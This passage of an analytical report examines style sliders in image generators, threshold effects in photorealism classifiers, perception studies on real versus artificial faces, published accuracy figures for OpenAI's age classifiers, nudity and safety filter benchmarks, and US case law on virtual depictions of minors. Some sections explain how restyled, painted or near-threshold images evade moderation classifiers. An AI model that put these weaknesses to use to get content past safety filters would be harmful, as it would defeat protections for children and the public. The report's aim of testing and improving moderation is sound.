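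Xu, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Staying True to the Origin*, tried to repair the LoRA method. They train one LoRA for full-strength stylisation, freeze it, and then train a small extra table L and a set of offsets b for each of five strengths: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. To get a strength in between, they fit a smooth curve called a spline through the five sets of values and read off the point they need. A layer that receives input x then produces

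Wx + B(L(s) × s·Ax + b(s))

Each increase in strength took the pictures further from the originals and closer to the reference style, even at strengths not used in training. When Xu and colleagues scaled an ordinary LoRA instead, the style changed abruptly in the middle of the range. In their user survey, the spline method received 41 percent of the votes for smoothest transition, while two morphing systems received 32 and 28 percent. The morphing systems had the advantage of being given the finished stylised picture as a target.

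### Where the sliders are uneven

Turning up a slider does not always make a picture visibly more stylised. Kontinuous Kontext did less well in a test by a rival team, Zarei and colleagues. They assembled 285 editing tasks, covering style, lighting, facial features and other attributes, and had each system produce eight pictures per task at evenly spaced strengths. Two AI models then judged which of two neighbouring pictures showed the stronger edit. They picked the picture made at the higher strength 70 percent of the time for Kontinuous Kontext and 78 percent for the team's own system, while chance would give about 50 percent. Ties counted as failures, so some of the shortfall comes from neighbours too similar to rank.

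The same setting can also affect different pictures very differently. In *MotifFlow*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) ran five style-transfer methods on 50 pairs of content and style images. With two of the older methods, each picture changed little over most of the setting's range, then switched almost completely within a narrow part of it, at a point that varied from picture to picture. They measured the change on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change and, according to Reimann and colleagues, anything above 0.45 is a major change of content. At the default setting of one method, Attention Distillation, the middle 80 percent of pictures ranged from 0.32 to 0.71, so some were moderately restyled while others lost most of their content. Xie and Kitahara's own method kept this spread to 0.19 or less at every setting.

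Platforms therefore have to judge the picture itself and can't rely on the slider setting, for example by counting everything above 0.6 as a drawing. A strength of 0.6 has different effects in different systems, and in some systems its effect varies from picture to picture. Moderators also usually have no record of the setting used to make a picture.

### Style has several dimensions

A single slider also combines several differences between a photograph and a drawing into one setting. At least four matter for the test images: proportions, surface texture, lighting and line. These can change separately.

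Reimann and colleagues built separate sliders for some elements of style. Their system can thicken outlines, raise local contrast, darken shadows or enlarge brushstrokes while leaving the rest of the picture mostly alone. They also trained a "realism scale" on real artworks paired with AI-generated photographic versions. *SliderEdit* (2025) similarly gives each part of a written request its own slider, but Zarei and colleagues found that moving one SliderEdit slider could disturb the attribute controlled by another.

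Even a single slider can change colours, brushwork and larger motifs at different rates. In Xie and Kitahara's system, the colours nearly matched those of the style image at the lowest setting. By half strength, the brushwork had undergone about 95 percent of its total change across the slider's range, while larger motifs, such as swirls or leaf shapes, kept developing. Xu and colleagues saw a similar order, in which colour and tone changed first and contours and dense texture later. A portrait halfway along such a slider might have cartoon colours but still have photorealistic skin.

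Proportions often hardly change, because most style-transfer systems are designed to preserve the layout of the original. When Xie and Kitahara removed the part of their system that does this, the results looked more like the style image, but facial features became distorted. A style slider may therefore make a photograph look painted without exaggerating any features. Patreon lists exaggerated features and a painterly appearance together as signs of illustration, but a generator can produce either without the other.

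Style can also vary between regions of an image. Xie and Kitahara's method can apply one style to the subject of a picture and another to the background, or blend two styles across the whole picture with weights 1 − w and w. Zarei and colleagues' method can limit a gradual edit to an area the user marks, leaving the rest unchanged.

Images C and D are therefore different kinds of hybrid. In C, style varies by dimension within one face, while in D it varies by region. A classifier that reduces style to one score has to weight each dimension and region. If proportions and texture have equal weight, C gets the same score as a portrait with normal proportions and painted skin, although the two look very different.

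### Why almost identical images get opposite decisions

Suppose a platform blocks photorealistic pictures of people and allows stylised ones. Its classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how photographic it looks, and the platform blocks any picture that scores at or above a set threshold. A series of pictures could then change gradually from a photographic portrait, which the platform blocks, to a cartoon of the same person, which it allows.

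If the score changes continuously along the series, it must cross the threshold on its way down, by the intermediate value theorem. Pictures on either side of that point receive opposite decisions. If the pictures also change continuously, one can choose a pair, one from each side, that look as similar as one likes.

Only the pictures need to change continuously to produce the awkward pair. The series can then be divided into so many steps that neighbours look the same. The platform blocks the first picture and allows the last, so somewhere it must block one picture and allow its neighbour. If the score also changes continuously, both of these pictures score close to the threshold, so the platform can at least recognise them as close calls.

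As an example, the table shows the commuter from Image A, cropped to a portrait, at eleven style strengths from photograph (0) to flat cartoon (1). The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Style strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
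| Decision | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The decision changes between strengths of 0.5 and 0.6. Those two portraits might still look noticeably different, so suppose the user makes more versions between them and the score falls in a straight line. The platform blocks the portrait at 0.58, where the score is 0.516, and allows the one at 0.59, where it is 0.498, though few people could tell them apart. The portraits at 0 and 0.5 receive the same decision, although one is an ordinary photograph and the other is halfway to a cartoon.

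Changing the threshold only changes the strength at which the decision flips. At 0.70 it would flip between strengths 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.30 between 0.7 and 0.8. Adding a third outcome, such as sending doubtful pictures to a human reviewer, would create two thresholds instead of one. If the score does not fall steadily, it can cross the threshold several times, and the platform would then block a portrait that is more stylised than one it allows. Results from Zarei and colleagues suggest this could happen, since the pictures themselves do not always become steadily more stylised.

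A digital picture is a grid of whole numbers, so it changes in small steps rather than continuously. A program could turn the photograph into the cartoon by changing one colour value in one pixel by one level at a time, and at some point a single invisible change would reverse the decision. Most of the pictures in between would be meaningless patchworks that nobody would want. With a slider, every picture in between can be presentable, so people will make and post pictures close to the point where the decision changes.

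This holds for any program or person, however accurate, that always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same picture. Only experiments can show how often real classifiers go wrong and where ordinary viewers would put the line.

If a slider is uneven and the picture jumps from looking like a photograph to looking like a cartoon, a platform could put its threshold at the jump, and the pictures on either side would really look different. Such jumps do occur, and *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) compares them to phase transitions, like water turning to ice. Within a phase, a small change in the latent produces a limited change in the picture, but the paper finds no such limit at the boundary between phases.

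But a policy should not rely on these gaps. In the methods that Xie and Kitahara tested, the jump came at a different point for each picture. Developers are also working to remove the jumps because users dislike them. Zarei and colleagues train their system to make the picture at the midpoint of any two settings resemble the average of the pictures at those settings. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on their measure of even change, which also rewards carrying out the edit in full. None of the earlier systems scored above 0.68. As sliders improve, users will find it easier to stop in what used to be a gap.

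### Changing the style after approval

A decision based on style applies only to the version of the picture that the platform checked. Its creator can restyle the picture later, often with software from another company. Reimann and colleagues' style sliders work on existing photographs as well as generated pictures, although the process sometimes introduces flaws. Parihar and colleagues showed that their system can edit a picture it has already edited, with a separate strength for each change. Ordinary filters could make photographs look like cartoons or watercolours long before diffusion models existed.

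A generator might allow a cartoon of a commuter at a bus stop, and another program might then make it look photographic by inventing pores, fabric texture and reflections. Viewers would be more likely to take the result for a record of a real event.

Restyling a picture usually changes its subject very little. Xu and colleagues, and Xie and Kitahara, both count it as a failure if their systems change what a picture shows. If a generator approves a picture because of who is in it and what they are doing, that approval will usually still be justified after restyling, but it may not be if the generator approved the picture because it was a drawing.

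A website that hosts finished works, such as Patreon, can check a restyled picture when someone uploads it, but the company whose generator made the original may never see the new version.

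## Where people and classifiers place the line

Developers train a style classifier on pictures that people have labelled, then test it on others. If people disagree about a picture, the classifier has no correct answer to learn. Some of the closest evidence on where people draw the line comes from psychological studies of how people tell real faces from artificial ones.

### A jump on a smooth scale

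People perceive a scale categorically if they experience gradual change as a jump from one kind of thing to another. In a rainbow, for example, the wavelength of light changes smoothly, but people see bands of colour. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) describes two tests for this. First, people's labels must switch abruptly at some point on the scale. Second, people must find it easier to tell apart two pictures on either side of that point than two equally different pictures on the same side. Passing only the first test is weaker evidence, because people who have to choose between two labels must switch somewhere.

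Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, used both tests. They paired pictures of 20 dolls, statues and other artificial faces with photographs of similar-looking people, and used software to morph each pair into a smooth series. Sixty students rated 11 evenly spaced pictures from each series on a seven-point scale from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive". The students were undecided at 64 percent human, though they would have been undecided at 50 percent if their ratings had followed the mixture. When they scrolled through a series in steps of 2 percent to pick the first face that looked alive, they stopped on average at 67 percent.

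For the other test, 25 new participants saw two faces for half a second each and judged whether they were identical. Faces that differed were always about 18 percentage points apart on the scale. The researchers scored how well people told them apart using d′, on which 0 means guessing. The score was 0.78 for pairs with one face on each side of the tipping point, 0.43 for two almost human faces and 0.27 for two almost doll-like ones. Morphing blurs the pictures in the middle of a series, so the researchers also tried pairs that were equally blurred but mostly doll. The score for those was 0.46, which suggests that blurring doesn't explain the result.

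Later experiments found a steep switch in a different place, near the midpoint between doll and human. In *The Impact of Face Inversion on Animacy Categorization*, Balas, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2017) showed 26 people faces from four series that each went from doll to human in 11 steps. People saw each face for a fifth of a second and said whether it was real or a doll. Among the 24 people whose answers could be used, the switch did not shift significantly towards the human end. The researchers suspected that people need more than a fifth of a second to notice small signs of artificiality.

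In *Perceiving Animacy in Own- and Other-Species Faces*, Balas and Auen (2019) tested viewing times of 160, 320 and 640 milliseconds on 17 people and found that time alone made no significant difference. Turning the faces upside down did move the switch slightly towards the human end. Another possible explanation is that the participants were asked different questions. Looser and Wheatley's students rated how alive a face looked, while the later participants had to choose a label. If that explains the difference, moderators who rate how photographic a picture looks might draw the line in a different place from moderators who have to answer yes or no.

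### Reasons to doubt a single sharp line

A review by Kätsyri and colleagues found four studies that looked for an abrupt switch in labels between artificial and human faces, and three that also tested whether people could tell pictures apart more easily when they fell on opposite sides of that switch. All got positive results. But the review describes an experiment by Campbell and others in which people saw a series of faces from human to cow as categorical but one from human to monkey as continuous. Perhaps people put humans and monkeys in one broad category, and they might do the same with humans and humanlike characters.

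When the same students in Looser and Wheatley's own study rated the same pictures for pleasantness, their ratings rose in a nearly straight line from doll to human. So people may perceive an abrupt change when they judge whether a face is alive, but a gradual one when they judge something else about it.

These experiments also concern dolls, and a photograph of a doll is still a photograph, so the results show that people can draw a fairly sharp line across a smooth series of faces, but not where they would draw one between a photograph and a cartoon.

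The position of the line also varies with the images being blended. In Looser and Wheatley's study, 46 other people rated how realistic the artificial faces were. The less realistic the doll, the more of the human photograph a blend needed before it looked alive (a correlation of −0.6). If the same is true of drawings, a photograph blended with a flat cartoon would need to keep more of its original appearance to look photographic than one blended with a detailed oil painting. At the same style strength, the oil painting blend could then look photographic while the cartoon blend did not.

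Where viewers place the line also depends on who is pictured. Balas and Auen cite studies in which adults and children needed a larger share of the real face before they accepted a face of another race as real. A labelling team drawn mostly from one group might therefore call hybrid pictures of people from other groups "stylised" more often. Those people would then get less protection under a policy that is stricter about photorealistic people.

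### Shape, skin and eyes

A doll-to-human morph changes all the features of a face at once. In Image C only some features are photographic, so where people place the line depends on which features they rely on.

Looser and Wheatley showed 27 students small ovals cut from the faces, each containing only an eye, the mouth, the nose or a patch of skin. The eyes contributed more to the students' impression of life than any other feature. In *To Stylize or not to Stylize?*, Zell, Aliaga and colleagues (2015) started from scans of two real people and made computer-generated versions that combined stylised and realistic shapes and skin materials in different ways. Shape had the larger effect on how realistic the faces looked, while material mattered more for how appealing they were.

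If this holds for still pictures made by AI, most viewers would find Image C much less realistic than its pores and fine lines suggest, because of its oversized head and eyes. They could then easily disagree with a reviewer who classified it by counting the features Patreon lists.

People may be better at noticing that C is mixed than at deciding what to call it. Kätsyri and colleagues found little support for the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost human figures unsettle people, as a general rule, but good support for a narrower version in which mismatched features cause the reaction. In all four studies that combined artificial and humanlike features, people reacted more negatively to the mismatch. In three of four studies, they also reacted badly to unnatural features, such as enlarged eyes, on realistic faces. Moderators could probably learn to use this sense of mismatch, but a policy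 with only two categories gives them no way to record it.

### When the people who label pictures disagree

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), eight raters judged 1,500 generated pictures, including how easily they could mistake them for real photographs. Each picture received at least four votes. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for realism, compared with 0.85 for sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, and slightly over 0.60 for hate speech and harmful stereotypes.

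These raters agreed more about whether a picture was violent than about whether it looked real, perhaps partly because the realism question combined how well the generator had rendered the picture with how plausible the scene was. A well-rendered picture of an implausible scene, such as a mayor riding a dinosaur, would have been hard to rate. All eight raters shared a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes.

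Harm isn't always easier to agree on than realism. For *UnsafeBench*, a test of image safety classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled nearly 13,000 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge. Their agreement was about the same as for realism in the other study (kappa 0.47). People seem to agree best on narrow questions about what a picture shows.

Qu and colleagues labelled pictures by majority vote, with two of them labelling each picture and a third deciding if they disagreed. This works well for clear cases and badly near the line. Suppose 95 percent of people would call a picture photographic. A panel of three random raters will call it photographic by majority 99 percent of the time, and two separate panels will disagree only 1.4 percent of the time. If only 60 percent of people would call it photographic, a panel will do so 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² ×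 0.4 = 0.648), and two panels will disagree 46 percent of the time. The dataset records a firm label in both cases, so a classifier trained on it gets no information about which labels were close to chance.

### Sora's classifier and the problem of drawn children

In December 2024, OpenAI tested Sora's under-18 classifier, which was meant to enforce a style-based exception automatically. It was supposed to flag realistic children and no one else, so children in drawings should not have been flagged. Sora has since closed, so the test figures are historical.

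| Pictures tested | Number | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Correct answer | Accuracy as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | Flag | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | Don't flag | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | Don't flag | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | Don't flag | 69.24% |
| Total | 4,974 | 1,921 | 3,053 | | |

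OpenAI seems to have swapped the accuracy figures for fictitious and realistic adults. It printed 97.37 percent for fictitious adults, but the counts, 958 out of 965, give 99.27 percent, and 97.37 percent fits the realistic adults. The slip doesn't affect the overall results, which OpenAI gave as precision and recall. The classifier was right about 1,555 of the 1,921 pictures it flagged, a precision of 81 percent. It flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 pictures it should have flagged, a recall of 98 percent.

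The classifier missed only 34 realistic children, but it wrongly flagged 323 drawn ones. That was almost a third of the drawn children in the test and 88 percent of the classifier's false alarms. OpenAI wrote that the classifier might "occasionally" flag adults or non-realistic children by mistake, which is fair for adults but understates how often it flagged drawn children.

The classifier flagged only 7 of the 965 fictitious adults, so it could evidently distinguish drawn adults from drawn children. But it did badly at recognising that drawn children fell under the exception. An ordinary age classifier wouldn't have needed that step, so most of the false alarms resulted from having the exception. Without the exception, though, OpenAI would have refused all the drawn children instead of a third of them.

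Precision also depends on what people upload. OpenAI's test had about two drawn children for every three realistic ones. Let k be the number of drawn children per realistic child, and suppose that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates and the number of adults stays the same. Then

precision = 1,555 / (1,555 + 43 + 489k)

The 43 are adults the classifier wrongly flagged, and 489 is the number of drawn children it would flag if there were as many drawn children as realistic ones.

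| Drawn children per realistic child | 0.1 | 0.66 (OpenAI's test) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 94% | 81% | 75% | 60% | 38% | 24% |

Once there are more than about three drawn children for every realistic one, most of the flags are wrong. On a service popular with picture-book illustrators, precision could plausibly be 24 percent, even though the classifier would still catch 98 percent of realistic children. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the mix of pictures in the test and the mix that users upload.

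OpenAI built a successor classifier for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025 and tested it on close to 4,000 images. This time it reported a result for photographic style alone. The classifier identified photorealistic people of any age with 90.5 percent precision and 99 percent recall. The test included 2,033 such people, so the classifier must have found about 2,013 of them and wrongly flagged about 211 other images, or roughly one in nine of those that weren't photorealistic.

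OpenAI's classifier was less reliable when it had to judge age as well as photorealism. For photorealistic children, precision was 80 percent and recall 97 percent. For photorealistic adults, recall was only 78 percent, partly because OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. A user who wanted to edit a photograph of a young-looking adult might have been refused because the classifier mislabeled the adult as a child.

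Neither test had a category for hybrids, so these figures don't show how often either classifier would have labeled a face like the one in Image C photorealistic.

### Safety classifiers that react to style

Sora's classifier had to take style into account because OpenAI's policy made an exception for drawings. Other classifiers are meant to detect only a forbidden subject, such as nudity or violence, but they also react to style. As a result, a platform can have a style-based exception that isn't in its policy.

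Qu and colleagues took pictures from LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. After removing those they couldn't judge, they had about 10,000 pictures, including 4,048 they had labelled unsafe across 11 categories. They ran eight classifiers on the set and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

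Three filters for sexual content did worse on AI-generated pictures than on web images, with scores falling from 0.83 to 0.73, from 0.78 to 0.68 and from 0.65 to 0.60. A fourth filter, trained only on AI-generated pictures, scored 0.82 on those and 0.69 on web images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time that could answer questions about images, had the best overall score, 0.71. It scored only 0.61 when the researchers asked it to sort pictures into safe and unsafe without defining the terms.

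Many of the unsafe pictures that the classifiers missed were artistic renderings. To test whether style was the cause, Qu and colleagues took real-world pictures that the classifiers had correctly flagged and made painted versions at six increasing style strengths. They discarded any whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 102 painted versions. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the pictures as the style strength rose, though 17 originals are too few for a precise estimate. Changing the layout also led to more misses, so the classifiers may struggle with any picture that looks unlike their training data, not just painted ones.

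Whether these misses are mistakes depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by content and intention, regardless of form, and acknowledged that whether an unsafe subject remains unsafe in an artistic rendering is an open question. On a platform that permits painted violence, a classifier's decision to pass a painted battle is correct, but for the wrong reason. The same classifier might also pass a painting that the platform prohibits.

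Filters can make the opposite mistake and block art that a platform might want to allow. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available nudity filters on 143 contemporary artworks by almost 80 artists, all of which online platforms had censored; 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection; and 3,043 pornographic images. The researchers counted all the art as safe.

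| Share that each filter flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary art censored online | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble released, blocked the least art. But it also let through more than a quarter of the pornography, so Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive about nudity but no better at recognising art.

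All three filters flagged significantly more of the contemporary works than of the WikiArt nudes. Style may be part of the reason, since 67 percent of the contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. But the contemporary set contained only works that platforms had already removed, perhaps with similar software, so filters were likely to flag them.

The three filters often gave different results. All three flagged 5 of the 143 contemporary works and all three passed 55, but their results differed on the other 83 (58 percent). They also differed on 37 percent of the WikiArt nudes. One website could therefore accept a painter's work while another removed it under identical written rules. Two of the filters also flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones.

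Riccio and colleagues got better results with a model that used text as well as the picture. That makes sense, because a title or museum caption often shows that a work is art when the picture alone does not.

### Moderation systems in 2026

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their 1,500 rated pictures to test three moderation systems available to platforms: Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. Five open image generators made the pictures, some from ordinary news captions and some from harmful descriptions. The researchers counted a picture as flagged if a system scored it above 0.5, and took the human ratings as correct.

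| Precision / recall, in percent | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.0 / 20.1 | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 |
| Violence | 59.3 / 37.2 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 9.4 / 58.5 | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 |
| Hate speech | 22.4 / 56.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 9.9 / 31.7 | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

When OpenAI's system flagged a picture as sexual, it was almost always right, but it missed about 70 percent of the sexual pictures. Many of these misses are due to the threshold, the score a picture needs to be flagged. The system ranks pictures well: given a random harmful picture and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher 92 percent of the time for sexual content and 95 percent of the time for self-harm. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more harmful pictures but also cause more false alarms.

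For stereotypes, all three systems ranked pictures slightly worse than chance, so no threshold would help. Two of them, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's, have no category for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. These results don't apply to ChatGPT's image generator, whose pictures OpenAI checks with a separate reasoning model.

The researchers didn't compare the systems' performance on photographic and drawn pictures, but they did have people rate how realistic the harmful pictures looked. Raters considered 30.9 percent of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures clearly realistic, the highest share among the five generators, and only 1.7 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. A rule that covered only clearly photorealistic pictures would therefore have missed most of the harmful output of every generator in the study, although some of the rest looked at least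 potentially real to the raters. All five generators date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones would probably produce a larger share of lifelike pictures.

### Testing close to the line

A classifier can have a high average score and still get every hybrid wrong. If a test contains 990 obvious photographs and drawings and 10 hybrids, a classifier that gets only the obvious pictures right will score 99 percent.

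Boundary testing uses difficult pictures to find out where a classifier's decision boundary runs and whether people would put it in the same place. The boundary consists of all the pictures whose score exactly equals the threshold. One way to test it is to build contrast sets, small groups of pictures that differ in one feature at a time. People label every picture, and the classifier passes only if its labels match theirs for the whole group.

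Image C suits this method well because its proportions and skin can change independently. This example uses invented figures and a threshold of 0.50.

| Version of the portrait | People who call it photographic | Classifier's score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal proportions, photographic skin | 98% | 0.96 | Photorealistic |
| Cartoon proportions, photographic skin (Image C) | 30% | 0.71 | Photorealistic |
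| Normal proportions, painted skin | 40% | 0.34 | Stylised |
| Cartoon proportions, painted skin | 1% | 0.05 | Stylised |

The classifier agrees with most people on three of the four portraits, but fails the set because it disagrees on C. Its score depends more on skin than on proportions. Painting the skin lowers the score by more than 0.6, whichever proportions the face has, while changing the proportions lowers it by less than 0.3. The people in the example pay slightly more attention to proportions, much as Zell and colleagues' results would suggest. A developer who saw this could add more faces with cartoon proportions and photographic skin to the training pictures. With an ordinary test, the developer would see only one more error and might not learn its cause.

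A contrast set for Image D would vary the politician and the street separately. Patreon's rule for adult pages concerns how people look, so a classifier applying it should give the same answer whether the street behind the politician is painted or photographic. If the answer changes with the street, the classifier is responding to the wrong part of the picture.

Testers can also follow a gradual series of images and note where the classifier's decision flips. It has to flip somewhere, but the position can be a fault. In the series that turns the commuter in Image A into a cartoon, the invented classifier switched just below a style strength of 0.59. Suppose that nine out of ten people call the portrait a photograph up to 0.4, and nine out of ten call it a cartoon from 0.7. The classifier then switches where people disagree, so either answer is defensible. If it switched at 0.2, it would classify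 some images as cartoons that nearly everyone calls photographs.

People who want to evade a classifier can look for its weak spots too, so developers have a reason to keep detailed results of such tests private.

The point at which an image stops being classed as photographic may differ from face to face, so testers need to repeat the series with people of different ages, sexes and skin colours. When OpenAI published Sora's results, it warned that age classifiers may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. Where people draw the line between real and artificial faces also seems to vary with race. If a classifier stops treating one group's portraits as photographic at a style strength of 0.4 and another's at 0.7, a moderate cartoon filter would remove the stricter rule's protection from the first group but not the second.

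## How United States courts have treated virtual depictions

OpenAI and Patreon prohibit sexual depictions of minors in every style. The United States government has tried to do the same, and judges have had to decide how much it may prohibit. The hardest cases concern virtual depictions, which are images made without photographing the person or event they appear to show.

The rulings bind only the government, because the First Amendment does not restrict a private company's content policy. A platform may therefore refuse pictures that the government cannot ban.

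### Two routes to a conviction

Prosecutors can treat a sexual picture of a minor either as obscenity or as child sexual abuse material. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) reviews the Supreme Court decisions behind both approaches.

The test for obscenity comes from Miller v. California (1973). Jurors must find that an average person, applying community standards, would think the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one. They must also find that the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A drawing or a story can be obscene under this test, because it doesn't matter how the work was made or whether a real person appears in it.

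The other route dates from New York v. Ferber (1982), when the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual pictures of children even if the pictures are not obscene. The Court reasoned that making such a picture involves abusing a child, that the picture is a permanent record of the abuse, and that selling it gives people a motive to abuse more children. All three reasons depend on the picture showing a real child. The Court suggested that a film-maker who needed such a scene for artistic reasons could use an older actor or a simulation.

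Obscenity depends on a picture's content and how people judge it, while the Ferber rule depends on how the picture was made. Neither depends directly on style. Before image generators, a photographic appearance was strong evidence that a real child was involved, so judges seldom had to separate how a picture looked from how it was made.

The routes also differ in what people may keep at home. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had obscene films in his house. The state could regulate the trade in obscenity, but it could not punish someone merely for possessing it in private. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Court refused to extend this protection to sexual photographs of real children. It reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect victims by destroying the market for such pictures, not to control what Osborne thought.

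### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

In 1996, Congress tested the limits of Ferber by extending the federal ban on child pornography to every picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It expected software to produce convincing images without involving a real child. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" clause in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002).

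Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, found that neither obscenity law nor Ferber justified the clause. It was not an obscenity law, because prosecutors did not have to prove that a work was offensive or worthless. Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology and a Hollywood film in which an adult played a teenager. The clause also went beyond Ferber, because nobody had abused a child to make the pictures.

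Kennedy also rejected the government's other arguments. The government argued that abusers might use virtual images to seduce children, but Kennedy held that it could not ban material for adults because a child might see it. The government also argued that the images might encourage abusers, but it had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse. It further argued that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. Kennedy found that implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would sell as well.

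The government's last argument was that if lifelike virtual images were legal, prosecutors might be unable to prove that other images showed real children. Kennedy replied that the government could not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the majority that the clause could not cover films with young-looking adults, but she would have upheld it for virtual images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". That reading would have excluded cartoons and statues from the ban because nobody could mistake them for real children. This style-based exception would have had the same rationale as the argument that investigators cannot tell real victims from invented ones. The majority did not accept the exception because a lifelike image made without a child had no victim.

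Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority. He noted that the government had shown that defendants sometimes claimed their images were computer-generated, but had not shown that anyone had been acquitted that way. But he thought that if technology ever made such prosecutions impossible, the government might have a compelling reason to regulate some lawful images too.

### One law, two treatments of drawings

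Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which treats drawings in opposite ways in two of its provisions.

One provision rewrote the definition of child pornography along the lines O'Connor had suggested. It covers digital and computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary person would conclude that it showed an actual minor. The definition expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

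Photorealism serves as a proxy for a real victim. Prosecutors begin by showing that the picture looks real, but the defendant can still escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce it.

That arrangement made more sense in 2003, before anyone with a suitable laptop could generate a lifelike picture. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote a Senate committee report from that year, which called wholly virtual images of this kind "prohibitively expensive" to make and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. If nearly every lifelike picture showed a real child, few defendants would need the defence.

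The defence may also be hard to use, because someone who possesses an image may not know how another person made it. Kennedy had already said that making defendants prove their speech was lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the revised definition avoids these problems.

The other provision, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, relies on obscenity law. It applies to "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", the same four art forms that the "indistinguishable" definition excludes. Prosecutors need not show that the minor in the picture exists. The section covers people who produce, distribute, receive or possess such material. Receiving it carries a minimum of five years in prison, while simple possession has no minimum for a first offender.

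The main branch of Section 1466A requires the picture to be obscene under Miller. The other branch covers a picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in certain sexual acts and that lacks serious value. Congress reused the phrase the Supreme Court had just struck down and added only one of Miller's three requirements.

The two provisions treat cartoons differently because they serve different purposes. The "indistinguishable" definition helps prosecutors pursue pictures that may show a real victim, and an obvious cartoon can't be mistaken for a picture of a real victim. Section 1466A punishes offensive content, and a cartoon can be as offensive as a photograph.

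### The first cartoon cases

The leading early case under section 1466A is United States v. Whorley (2008). Dwight Whorley had used a computer at a Virginia state employment office to receive 20 Japanese cartoons. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene depictions of minors, and also convicted him over photographs of real children. Whorley argued that the cartoons showed no real people and that Stanley v. Georgia protected him.

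The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Congress had expressly removed any requirement that a real minor be involved, and that Stanley concerned possessing obscene material at home, not sending or receiving it.

In United States v. Handley (2008), a federal judge in Iowa considered the prosecution of Christopher Handley, a comics collector who had ordered Japanese comic books by mail. The judge struck down the part of section 1466A that did not require full obscenity, for much the same reason that the 1996 law had been struck down, but left the obscenity part in place. Handley then pleaded guilty to charges that included possession and received six months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court considered whether he had a right to keep the comics at home.

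After these rulings, a person could be convicted over a drawing if jurors found it obscene. Photorealism, which had mattered so much to O'Connor, was not part of the test.

### Seaton: a conviction for obvious cartoons

The case of Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, tested this more directly. Officers searched his home in December 2019 and found three sexual cartoons of minors on a computer. A forensic search also recovered about 300 abuse images of real children from deleted files.

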